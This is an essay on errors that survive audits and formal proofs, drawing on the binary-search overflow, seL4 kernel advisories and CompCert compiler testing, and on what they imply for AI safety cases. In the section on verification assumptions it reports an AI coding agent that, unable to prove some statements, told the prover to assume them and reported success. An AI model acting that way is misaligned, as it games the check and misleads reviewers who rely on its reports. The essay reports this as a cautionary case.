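# What residual defects in heavily audited software imply for AI safety cases

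## What audits, proofs and safety cases claim

A residual defect is an error that remains in software after its makers have finished all the review, testing and proof they planned. Such defects have been found in programs that experts have read for decades, and in and around programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness, such as the operating-system kernel seL4. Each discovery raises a question about other software that passed the same scrutiny. If the best available review finds nothing more, how likely is it that nothing harmful remains?

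The question now matters outside software engineering too, because some developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, have made safety cases part of their safety policies. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the evidence for AI models consists of searches that found no problems, and the value of such a search depends on what it could have found. A seven-line program shows how much the methods differ.

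### One small program

Binary search looks for a value (`key`) in a list of `n` items sorted in ascending order. It compares the value with the middle item, discards the half where the value cannot be, and repeats.

```
lo = 0;  hi = n - 1
while lo <= hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2
    if a[mid] < key:       lo = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  hi = mid - 1
    else:                  return mid
return -1
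```

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. A sensible tester would try an empty list, a list of one item, a value at either end of the list and a value missing from it. If the program passes, the tester knows that it works on those inputs but can only extrapolate to others.

In a code audit, people (or, lately, AI models) read the program and look for errors. Unlike a test, a reader can reason about inputs that nobody has run. But the result depends on which questions the reader thinks to ask, and a report of no errors is hard for others to check.

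Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, by Marché and Filliâtre, gives a specification for binary search. The program must return a number between −1 and n − 1, where n is the length of the list. If the number is 0 or more, the item at that position must equal the value sought. If it is −1 and the list is in order, the value must appear nowhere in the list. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, usually by software. The proof covers every input that the specification allows, including those that nobody will ever try.

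The program above is wrong. Jon Bentley published a version of it in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986), with a proof and tests, and the error went unnoticed for two decades until Bloch, a software engineer at Google, described it in *Extra, Extra* (2006). The third line adds `lo` and `hi`, and the sum can be too large to store. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which makes 2,147,483,647 the largest number available. When the program searches a list of 1.5 billion items for a value near the end, the first pass sets `mid` to 749,999,999 and moves `lo` up to 750,000,000. On the second pass, `lo + hi` should be 2,249,999,999, which exceeds that limit. The sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program tries to read an item at a negative position. Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's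 program. Writing `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` instead gives the same midpoint without the oversized sum.

Testers in the 1980s had no lists of a billion items. Readers saw the line as an average, which in ordinary arithmetic it is. Bentley's proof also treated it as an average, but he acknowledged in print from the start that the proof left something out. Bertrand Meyer recalls, in a series on binary search for Communications of the ACM, that Bentley called the proof unfinished by some standards and asked how one would rule out run-time errors such as overflow.

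Bentley's proof was a human argument on paper, but a machine-checked proof can also miss the overflow unless someone turns on the right check. Gobra, a verifier for Go programs, makes overflow checking optional. In the Viper Project's *Overflow Checking*, a page of Gobra's tutorial, Gobra warns about `(low + high) / 2` in the binary search example once the user turns that option on.

### Four places where an error survives a proof

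Hillel Wayne's newsletter article *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) sorts the failures of verified code into invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions. Wayne puts unverified code under assumptions. Making it a fourth class is useful because engineers can often address it by proving more of the code, whereas they cannot prove other assumptions, such as that a memory chip works.

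The first kind of error is a specification error, a mistake in the formal statement of what the system should do, so that code that meets it still does the wrong thing. Without Marché and Filliâtre's clause about what −1 must mean, a one-line program that always returns −1 would be provably correct, because −1 is in the permitted range and the program never returns a position that could be wrong.

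Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI coding agents write security software in SPARK, a language designed for proof. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. The prover still verified every statement it was given, and the opening handshake appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. No proof covered the error because nobody had specified that the key formula must match the published standard.

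Checking a specification is itself an audit, so it can miss errors too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about the proof assistant Lean, gives a one-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. An expert would spot that at once. The same post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. An error in those definitions would be much harder to spot.

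Verification assumptions are statements that a proof takes as true without proving them. Binary search needs a sorted list, and the Viper Project's *Binary Search* states this as a condition that the caller must meet. Marché and Filliâtre's version shows what is lost when the list is unsorted: a position that the program returns is still right, but a −1 no longer means that the value is absent. The verifier Gobra assumes that integers have 64 bits unless the user chooses 32, but Go permits either size, so a proof about overflow holds for one configuration and may fail for the other. Assumptions can also be added to avoid a difficult proof. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some statements about a cryptographic routine, it told the prover to assume them and reported success; a human reviewer caught it.

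Wayne points out that the overflow bug could count as a wrong property or as a broken assumption. The second reading seems better to me, though only for the purpose of repair, because Bentley's property was right for unbounded integers and the machine's integers were bounded.

The third class is unproved code around the proof. Other code has to sort the list before binary search can use it. If that code sorts numbers as text, 10 comes before 9, and the search will miss entries while still meeting its specification. In Philipp's software, the network connections and the source of random numbers are unproved. The prover checks how the rest of the program uses those parts, but not the code inside them. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, is also unproved, so a fault in it could make the running program violate a guarantee proved for the source code. The line between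 this class and the second is partly convention, since start-up code that a proof explicitly assumes to be correct is also unproved.

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for a family of cryptographic proofs, includes the theorem statement in that base, because a checker will accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem even though it doesn't establish the intended property. Even CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, needed a careful account of what its guarantee assumed without proof.

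Finally, the proof tool is itself software and has bugs. A faulty checker could wrongly certify that `lo + hi` never overflows. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, led to the repair of fifty bugs in Frama-C, a platform that checks C programs against specifications like Marché and Filliâtre's. Wayne considers prover bugs far rarer than the other failures, but they do occur in the core checker, the part that matters most. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's core checker accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a second, independently written checker, in a version one week old, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean now comes with additional checkers, one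 of which has its own proof of consistency. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) expects any remaining errors to lie mostly in the compiler and run-time system beneath that checker, which would put them in the third class.

### Safety cases

Safety cases grew out of industries where a single failure can kill many people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), the judge Lord Cullen explains the change of approach by comparing two disasters. In 1862 a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery and 204 miners suffocated, and Parliament then required a second shaft or outlet for every seam. The explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974, and the toxic release at Seveso in Italy two years later, led to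 regulations in 1984 that instead required manufacturers to show they had identified and controlled their major hazards, and left the means largely to them. Cullen reasoned that major accidents often come from several factors coinciding, and that history seldom repeats itself exactly.

Cullen had led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The first of the inquiry's 106 recommendations was a compulsory safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Independent assessors usually examine and challenge the argument in a safety case. Critics nonetheless blame poor safety cases for encouraging a "tick-box" attitude that contributed to accidents. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) take this criticism seriously in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, their review of practice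 in six British industries.

The argument is structured as a tree. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a top claim that rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims or on evidence. A claim that rests directly on evidence, with no further argument, is a leaf claim.

Suppose a hospital uses the seven-line program to look up drug doses. The top claim of the safety case might be that the lookup will not cause a wrong dose. It would rest on the claims that the program meets its specification for lists of up to 100,000 entries, that the list is always in order, and that the list never grows past that limit. A proof would support the first of these, tests of the import routine the second, and a hard limit in the database the third.

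A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if it were true. Here, one defeater is that a supplier's update might add new drugs to the end of the list without re-sorting it. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be "indefeasible", with no credible doubt left unanswered, and they want opponents to attack it before anyone relies on it. For a leaf claim that rests on a proof, the four classes of surviving error are an obvious first set of defeaters.

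*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that an AI model is safe. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A control argument is that the model could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the model will not cause one, even if it could, because it robustly behaves as its developers intend. The fourth, for much more powerful systems, is deference to credible AI advisors.

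### Three statements that sound alike

"No known defects" means only that people have looked for defects and know of none. This was true of Bentley's program for twenty years, even though the program had a defect the whole time. The strength of that evidence depends on who searched, for how long and by what means.

A proof can support the claim that a program has no defects of a stated kind. The prover established 49,280 facts about the programs in Philipp's collection, but for every network protocol and every scheme designed to resist quantum computers, the proofs mainly ruled out run-time errors, such as overflow and reads outside a list. In one of those schemes, FrodoKEM, an encoding routine was correct for the smallest of the standard's settings and wrong for the larger ones. Standard test data for the larger settings exposed the mistake, which did not contradict the proven claim about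 run-time errors.

The claim "the risk is below a stated level" concerns harm in use. Rushby (2010), in *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, defines risk as the severity of a bad outcome multiplied by its frequency. He observes that a bug is not random, since it produces the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. Chance determines when those circumstances arise, so a risk estimate depends on the operational profile, the mix of inputs that a system meets in real use. The hospital with 100,000 drugs could run Bentley's original line forever without an overflow, so a known defect can carry negligible risk. Risk can also rise while the code stays the same, as it did when lists of a billion items became common at companies like Google.

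Rushby calls fault-free aircraft software an unrealistic goal, and an unnecessary one because regulators ask for a failure rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10⁸ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems whose failure could be catastrophic, each system is allowed about one failure in 10⁹ hours. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch an objective of the same form for an AI model, which is to keep its probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year.

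Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases tend to treat a model as safe to deploy because its developer could not find problems with it. An aircraft, they argue, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with test flights as one step among many. The objection is a little unfair to Clymer and colleagues, whose inability argument includes claims about the search itself. The developer must argue that further training reliably brings out any dangerous abilities the model has, and that the red team, the people hired to look for ways to cause harm with the model, is about as good at finding them as users will be. Those claims could connect a search that found nothing to a level of risk. They are also the hardest to support, and Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy.

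## The defect record of the seL4 kernel

seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. Its developers publish both their theorems and their security advisories, so anyone can compare the two. No other software can contain a kernel's mistakes, so a single error may expose every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, estimates that they contain thousands of faults, based on a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines.

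seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers moved as much code as they could out of privileged mode. Device drivers, for example, run as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the first version with a complete proof, which had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. Programs on seL4 get their authority from capabilities, tokens that each grant a particular right, such as the right to use a given block of memory.

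### From specification to machine code

The proof connects several descriptions of the same kernel at different levels of detail. The abstract specification, at the top, has 4,900 lines that state what the kernel must do on each system call or interrupt, but not how it must do it. Its scheduler, which chooses the program thread to run next, may pick any thread that is ready, or an idle thread. The team generated the executable specification, the next level down, from a working prototype written in Haskell. Its scheduler searches the queues of waiting threads from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first thread that can run. The C code, at the bottom, carries out the same search with pointers and arrays. The team wrote it by hand for speed.

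Klein and colleagues proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning that it can do nothing the higher level does not allow. The proof uses a relation R(σ, s), which holds when a state σ of the higher-level description matches a state s of the lower-level one. It must show that whenever R(σ, s) holds and the lower level can move from s to s′, the higher level can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds. If the states match at the start, the higher level can therefore match every later step of the lower level. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

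Most of the work was in proving more than 150 invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that must be true before and after every system call. The model lets user programs do anything, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as well-behaved ones. Unlike a failure rate, the theorem therefore does not depend on the operational profile.

The scheduler also shows how a specification error could survive. In the Haskell version, the word `reverse` makes the search begin at the highest priority. If the programmer had left it out, seL4 would have run its lowest-priority threads first. The executable specification would still have refined the abstract one, which accepts any ready thread, and C code with the same mistake would also have passed verification.

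Later proofs extended the chain at both ends. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes an automatic proof that the compiled machine code does what the C code means. This proof removed the compiler and the linker, which assembles the compiled pieces, from the trusted computing base. Automatic solvers handle some of its steps, so the result is not strictly one theorem in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant the team used for the rest.

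The security theorems are at the upper end. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authority, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without authority. Availability means that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources. A further proof covers a tool that sets up a system from a written description of which program may access what. Klein and colleagues valued these theorems for narrowing the gap between the specification and what people want from a kernel. However, the theorems have conditions. For example, confidentiality holds between the security domains that a developer defines, not between every pair of threads.

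This applies only to verified configurations of seL4, which are builds, each for a particular processor and set of options, that the proofs cover. Different configurations have different proofs. RISC-V, an open processor design, was the first 64-bit architecture to get the machine-code proof, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a blog post from the project. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, did not finish the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors until August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026).

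### What the proofs take as given

In 2009 Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and proved the rest. The boot code, which was about 1,200 lines, and the assembly code together made up roughly a fifth of the kernel. By 2014 the machine-code proof had made it unnecessary to assume the compiler was correct, but the other assumptions remained.

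Cache management turned out to be very important. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data from main memory, and the kernel must sometimes make the processor write those copies back or discard them, using special instructions that lie outside the C language. The 2009 model represents these instructions as functions that may change the hardware's state but not the C program's memory. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that this is true only if the kernel uses the instructions correctly, and they relied on ordinary testing to check that it does.

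They described the gap as a decision about resources rather than a limit of the method, and suggested a way to narrow it. Programmers could add assertions to the kernel, for instance that it always discards old address translations after changing a page table. Each assertion would then need its own proof.

Hardware has also broken the assumptions. Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors disclosed in 2018, let ordinary programs read a kernel's memory. seL4 needed a workaround even though its code matched its specification. The notes for version 9.0.0 from seL4 (2018) describe one for 64-bit x86 processors, the Intel and AMD family, that hides all but a small part of the kernel from the programs running on it.

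### Errors found before and during the first proof

The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, including the prototype. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and libraries, and was 200,000 lines long. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Klein and colleagues estimated that a high-level certificate for seL4 under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security, would have cost $87 million, based on an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line. They thought certification would have given far less assurance than the proof.

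The first stage of the proof, which compared the two specifications, led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. The algorithmic bugs were mainly missing checks on user input, side effects that disrupted another part of the kernel midway through an operation, and wrong assumptions about what would be true at a given point. Typos were also surprisingly common, although the prototype had run real software and the team considered it relatively well tested.

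The second stage compared the executable specification with the C code. Student projects and an effort to port the kernel to x86 had already exposed 16 defects in the code, and the proof exposed another 144. The first stage had dealt with flawed algorithms, so these were all slips in which programmers had mistyped something, misread the specification, or updated one place and forgotten another. The Arm interrupt controller, for example, returns the value 255 when no interrupt is active. The code tested for 255 in most places but for zero in one. Many of these slips could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

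The proof found nine defects in the C code for every one found by use. The comparison is rough because a few student projects and a port are not a thorough test campaign, but they came before the proof, when the easy errors had not yet been found. The 160 defects amount to about 18 per 1,000 lines, far above Heiser's rule of thumb, though this was new code and the rule is about software in general use.

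The counts for the specifications need more careful interpretation, because refinement exposes an error only when two levels disagree or when a level fails to preserve its own invariants. A mistake like the missing `reverse` would have caused neither. Klein and colleagues anticipated the complaint that a proved kernel has exactly the bugs of its specification, and they agreed. They argued that the abstract specification is nonetheless easier to check than the C code, because it is a third of the size when both are in the same notation and it uses simpler concepts.

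### The record since 2009

The seL4 Foundation, which oversees the kernel, reports in *seL4 Proofs* that no functional correctness defect has appeared in verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. That period includes more than 15 years of use, with hundreds of tests on every code change. The Foundation also reports no integrity defects in verified code since the integrity proofs. It cites a similar result for the CompCert compiler, where six processor-years of random testing found no case of the compiler generating incorrect code.

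The seL4 Foundation acknowledges defects in mature builds that have no proofs, such as those for several processor cores. Even for verified configurations, it reports "small defects in every class of unverified code", including hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code.

The 15-year record covers a program that kept changing. Developers had to repair the proofs each time they altered verified code, which can take a lot of work. One early change touched less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year of new proof work, or 17% of the original effort. The effort required helps explain why some widely wanted features went unverified for years. The version for mixed-criticality systems, which run urgent and less urgent tasks on the same processor, got its first functional correctness proof in June 2026, and only for RISC-V. The project has also dropped support for the ARMv6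 processors that the 2009 kernel ran on.

Security advisories describe the defects in more detail. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes three security fixes, *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes one, and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes three. The notes for version 15.0.0 list only ordinary changes. The announcement of version 17.0.0 in the Foundation's *seL4 News* mentions security-relevant changes but does not list them.

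| Fixed in | Defect and cause | Severity | Versions affected | Verified configurations affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | Crash on multicore Arm: the kernel followed a null pointer when it passed an interrupt to a virtual processor with no thread | Critical | 12.0.0 and 12.1.0 | No |
| 13.0.0 | Crash on 64-bit Arm: a cache instruction faulted on a page without write permission | Critical | All since 5.0.0 | No |
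| 13.0.0 | Old data still visible on Arm: the kernel cleared memory but did not flush the change to main memory | Medium | All since 4.0.0 | Not stated; the fault was in cache handling |
| 14.0.0 | Crash on x86: the kernel kept incorrect records of virtual processors | Critical | 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 | No |
| 16.0.0 | Crash on 32-bit Arm: a cache instruction faulted on memory that was no longer mapped | Critical | All earlier versions | Yes |
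| 16.0.0 | Escape from a virtual machine on 64-bit x86: the kernel could jump to an attacker's address | Critical | 13.0.0 to 15.0.0 | No |
| 16.0.0 | Register leak on Arm: the kernel mishandled a register when switching between threads in hypervisor mode | Medium | All earlier versions on 32-bit; since 9.0.0 on 64-bit | Yes |
| 17.0.0 | Not itemised in the announcement | Not given | Not given | The audit covered their unproved code |

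All seven itemised defects involve either caches or support for virtual machines. Five were critical, and four of those affected only unverified builds. Some were old. The register leak had been in the 64-bit Arm kernel for eight years, since version 9.0.0 came out in April 2018.

The virtual machine escape was a newer defect, introduced in version 13.0.0 along with support for 64-bit virtual machines on x86. If the processor failed to enter the virtual machine, the kernel could jump to an address chosen by an attacker and run the attacker's code with full privileges. The attack required both a malicious virtual machine and the cooperation of its monitor, the program that manages it, which many systems trust. The multicore crash had a similar condition. In its advisory, the Foundation conceded that people generally assumed this unproved combination of features worked, though nobody had tested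 it thoroughly.

### The cache-maintenance crash

The 32-bit Arm crash deserves a closer look because it reached kernels with proofs. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones with the help of page tables. A block of physical memory is called a frame. A thread with the right capabilities could crash the system in three steps:

1. It mapped a page table into an address space and mapped a frame through it.
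2. It unmapped the page table. The frame was no longer reachable at its old address, but the capability for the frame was now stale: it still looked like one for a mapped frame.
3. It used the stale capability to request cache maintenance on the frame.

The kernel did not check whether the frame was still mapped. If it was not, the processor could not translate the address in the cache instruction, and the resulting fault inside the kernel crashed the whole system. The seL4 Foundation lists all previous versions as affected. If that includes the first open-source code of July 2014, the defect was publicly visible for twelve years.

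The Foundation explains that the crash affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works. The 2009 model suggests how this happened. Cache instructions cannot fault in that model, so neither specification needed to include a check for unmapped frames, and C code without the check could match both. The theorem that the kernel never crashes was still valid because it is conditional on the proofs' assumptions.

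Yet a proof could have caught the missing check. Looking up whether a frame is mapped is ordinary kernel work, of a kind that the proofs cover elsewhere. An assertion like those Klein and colleagues proposed in 2009 could have stated that the frame is mapped before any cache instruction touches it. This would have been false for a stale capability, so the attempt to prove it would have failed and pointed to the defect.

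Instead, the project relied on tests. The seL4 Foundation calls its tests of machine interfaces such as caching fairly dense, but they evidently missed this sequence of steps. Two years earlier, the developers had fixed a similar crash, in which a cache instruction on 64-bit Arm faulted on a page without write permission. The seL4 Foundation correctly noted at the time that this fault did not affect 32-bit Arm, but 32-bit Arm had a separate fault.

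### The 2026 audit

By mid-2026 the developers were deliberately looking for this sort of defect. They said version 16.0.0, released in July, focused partly on validating assumptions and improving checks in unproved code. For version 17.0.0, released later that year, they audited the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover, and fixed problems in unverified configurations.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, reported some of the issues. In its announcement, the seL4 Foundation thanked the company for its "constructive and actionable" reports and recommended that users upgrade. The announcement does not give the number of defects, their severity, or Anthropic's method, so it is poor evidence about how AI models compare with human auditors.

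The audit is better evidence about the unproved code, where it found security-relevant problems even after more than a decade of public availability and expert attention. The announcement reports no fault in the proved code, but this adds little to the existing record because the audit focused on other code.

### Errors in the specification

Few specification errors are on record since 2009. The clearest candidate was found during the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm. After a virtual machine's monitor changed the machine's timer settings, a particular series of thread switches could cause the kernel to restore the old settings. Alison Felizzi and Ryan Barry found the problem independently, and the seL4 Foundation lists the fix under version 14.0.0.

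A functional correctness proof for 64-bit Arm came before the integrity proof. If the earlier proof covered the code in question, the specification must have permitted the lost change, so both the code and the specification were wrong. This is an inference, because the release notes do not classify the error. It would match what happened in 2009, when people found errors in a description of the kernel by trying to prove something new about it.

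The mixed-criticality proofs exposed more errors. The seL4 Foundation credits them with some of the fixes in version 16.0.0 but does not say which. That release put missing failure information into error messages and added a missing check on a queue. Version 14.0.0 had already corrected a call that returned messages labelled as empty when they had content. The mixed-criticality kernel did not yet have a finished proof, so these errors had not survived one. They resemble the errors that the original team found while working toward its first theorem.

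A specification can also be correct and still suit its users badly. For years, the information-flow proof required developers to set the amount of processor time for each security domain when they built the kernel, and it could not change while the system ran. Proofcraft reports that this made the guarantee hard to use. A virtual machine, for example, might need long turns while it starts up and short ones afterwards. A new interface, available with its proof since the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026), lets a running system switch schedules.

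The project does test its specification. Some of its tests run verified code to check that the kernel does what the developers intended, rather than what they specified. The seL4 Foundation does not say how many errors these tests have caught, and the release notes may list a corrected specification only as an interface change. The short list of defects is therefore weak evidence that the specification is right, and much weaker than the evidence that the code matches it.

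### Why the clean record and the crashes are both true

A functional correctness defect is a difference between the C code and its specification. If the proof assistant is sound, the model of C is accurate and the assumptions hold, proved code cannot contain one. For this reason, the seL4 Foundation calls the absence of such defects unsurprising. The record is still useful, because a flaw in the proof assistant or in the model of C could have let a defect through, and years of tests and deployment have revealed none. How small a probability of failure the record justifies is a separate, statistical question.

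The number of defects in verified code stays at zero however often the proofs' assumptions fail. When cache handling fails, for example, the project attributes the failure to an assumption. The third defect in the table is a borderline case. The kernel had cleared some memory, but a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The seL4 Foundation wrote that, in a sense, this "breaks functional correctness". The count remains zero only because the proofs do not cover caches.

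The distinction is easy to lose in a summary. A slide from a talk by Heiser (2017) lists "kernel crash" among the things that are "provably impossible" in seL4. The same slide lists the exclusions, which include caches, start-up and multicore processors. The slide as a whole was accurate, but a program could already crash the verified 32-bit Arm kernel at that time, so an engineer who remembered only the first list would have wrongly believed that such a crash was impossible.

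In a safety case, the proof and the clean record would support the leaf claim that the C code of a verified configuration meets its specification. The broader claim that no program can bring the system down also needs evidence that the kernel handles caches and thread switches correctly. That evidence came from tests and audits, which had missed critical defects for years. The broader claim could still have held for particular systems while the kernel had the crash defect. Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for building fixed systems on seL4, do not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger the crash.

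## Random testing and expert analysis of the CompCert compiler

The seL4 project avoids trusting a compiler by checking the machine code it produces. CompCert is instead a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof, so one proof serves every program it compiles. Xavier Leroy began the project, and the first public release came out in March 2008. Researchers have since looked for errors by running huge numbers of random programs through the compiler, cataloguing everything its proof leaves out, and trying to prove a stronger theorem about it. Because these three methods were used on the same software, we can compare what each can find.

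A compiler works in stages. The front end works out the structure of the source code and the type of each value. The middle end rewrites the program to make it faster, for instance by replacing a sum of two known numbers with the answer. The back end picks instructions for a particular processor and which values to keep in registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. A mistake at any stage can cause a miscompilation, in which the compiler turns correct source code into a program that does something else, usually without a warning.

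### What the theorem covers

CompCert's theorem guarantees that if the compiler successfully compiles a C program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. Monniaux (2023) explains in *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* that "observable" covers calls to external functions and accesses to variables marked `volatile`; the compiler may rearrange everything else.

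In *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, Kang, Kim and colleagues write the conclusion of CompCert's correctness theorem as Behav(s) ⊇ Behav(t), where s is the source program, t is the compiled program, and Behav is the set of things an observer might see a program do. The source can have several permitted behaviours because C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. The compiled program must not do anything outside that set. Version 2.4 had 19 passes, each with its own proof, and these proofs can be combined because if no pass adds a behaviour, the whole compiler adds none.

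The proof of a compiler pass resembles the refinement proofs for seL4, but CompCert's developers usually work in the opposite direction and show that the new program can match every step of the old one. This is easier because one source instruction often becomes several target instructions. Assembly code has only one possible next step at any point, so after combining the proofs for all the passes, the developers can reverse the result and show that the source program can match the assembly code.

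CompCert's theorem has two conditions, that compilation succeeds and that the source program has no undefined behaviour. A compiler that stopped with an internal error on every input would therefore satisfy the theorem. Undefined behaviour matters because the C standard allows anything to happen after certain operations, such as reading outside an array. Jon Bentley's binary search performs such a read when its midpoint overflows, and from then on the theorem places no limit on what the compiled program does.

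The proof also omits some early and late stages of compilation that a user might suppose it covers. The table is based on *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), with dates from the CompCert project's website.

| Stage | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing the text and splitting it into symbols | No |
| Parsing, which builds a tree from the symbols | Much of it, since version 2.3 (2014) |
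| Elaboration, which simplifies the tree and adds types | No, though a proved type checker has examined the result since version 2.5 (2015) |
| Translation and optimisation, down to abstract assembly | Yes |
| Expanding shorthand instructions and printing the assembly text | No |
| Assembling and linking | No; CompCert uses outside tools, such as those of GCC |

AbsInt, which sells CompCert, says in its factsheet *CompCert C Compiler* (2025) that the proof covers every transformation from the syntax tree to the generated assembly code. This slightly overstates the proof's scope, because the proved code produces a data structure that describes the assembly, and unproved code turns that structure into the text that the assembler reads.

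### Six CPU-years of random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to write random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from its global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one differed from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault, so the researchers didn't need to know the correct checksum in advance.

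The hard part was generating C programs with only one correct result. C has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. A program that depended on any of them could give different results under two correct compilers. Csmith therefore builds a program piece by piece, choosing each at random from a grammar and discarding any that fails its safety checks. It wraps arithmetic in functions that guard against overflow, and tracks every pointer so that the program never dereferences one whose target no longer exists.

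Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, and GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. One version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

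The most common cause was a faulty safety check in an optimisation. LLVM, for example, can simplify "x equals a, or x is less than b" to "x is less than b", provided that a is less than b. When a was 0 and b was −3, one version compared them as unsigned numbers, which treated −3 as a number above four billion. The check therefore passed, and the compiled program gave the wrong answer whenever x was 0.

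CompCert also had errors. Version 1.6 for PowerPC processors miscompiled the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. Since `(1 && x)` is always 0 or 1, the comparison is always true, but CompCert treated it as unsigned and got false. This bug and five like it were in the unproved front end, and Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to cover the conversions involved. Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. Because the model did not limit the size of an offset, CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. There were also a handful of crashes.

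Csmith found no middle-end errors in CompCert, although it found them in every other compiler. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing. The absence of middle-end errors is good evidence for the proof because Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to target the middle end, where it found 49 of its 79 GCC bugs.

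However, the six CPU-years of testing covered only part of the C language. Csmith's programs had no floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamically allocated memory. A union is a C structure whose fields share the same storage, and release notes from CompCert (2018) list a bug that produced wrong code for unions containing several bit fields. More testing with the same kinds of programs would not have found that bug.

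Ordinary measures of thoroughness, such as line coverage, would not have helped anyone judge the search either. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs to GCC's test suite, the share of GCC's lines that the tests executed rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%. They had expected a much larger rise because the programs had found so many bugs.

### A million programs without a difference

*Trust, But Verify*, a later blog post by Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, describes two further runs of a million programs each. He compared CompCert with recent versions of GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, with optimisation off in both of those compilers. In the first run, CompCert 2.0 made no mistakes and GCC made one. In the second, he had CompCert 2.1 do a lot of inlining, a new optimisation that copies a function's body into the place that calls it, and none of the three compilers made a mistake.

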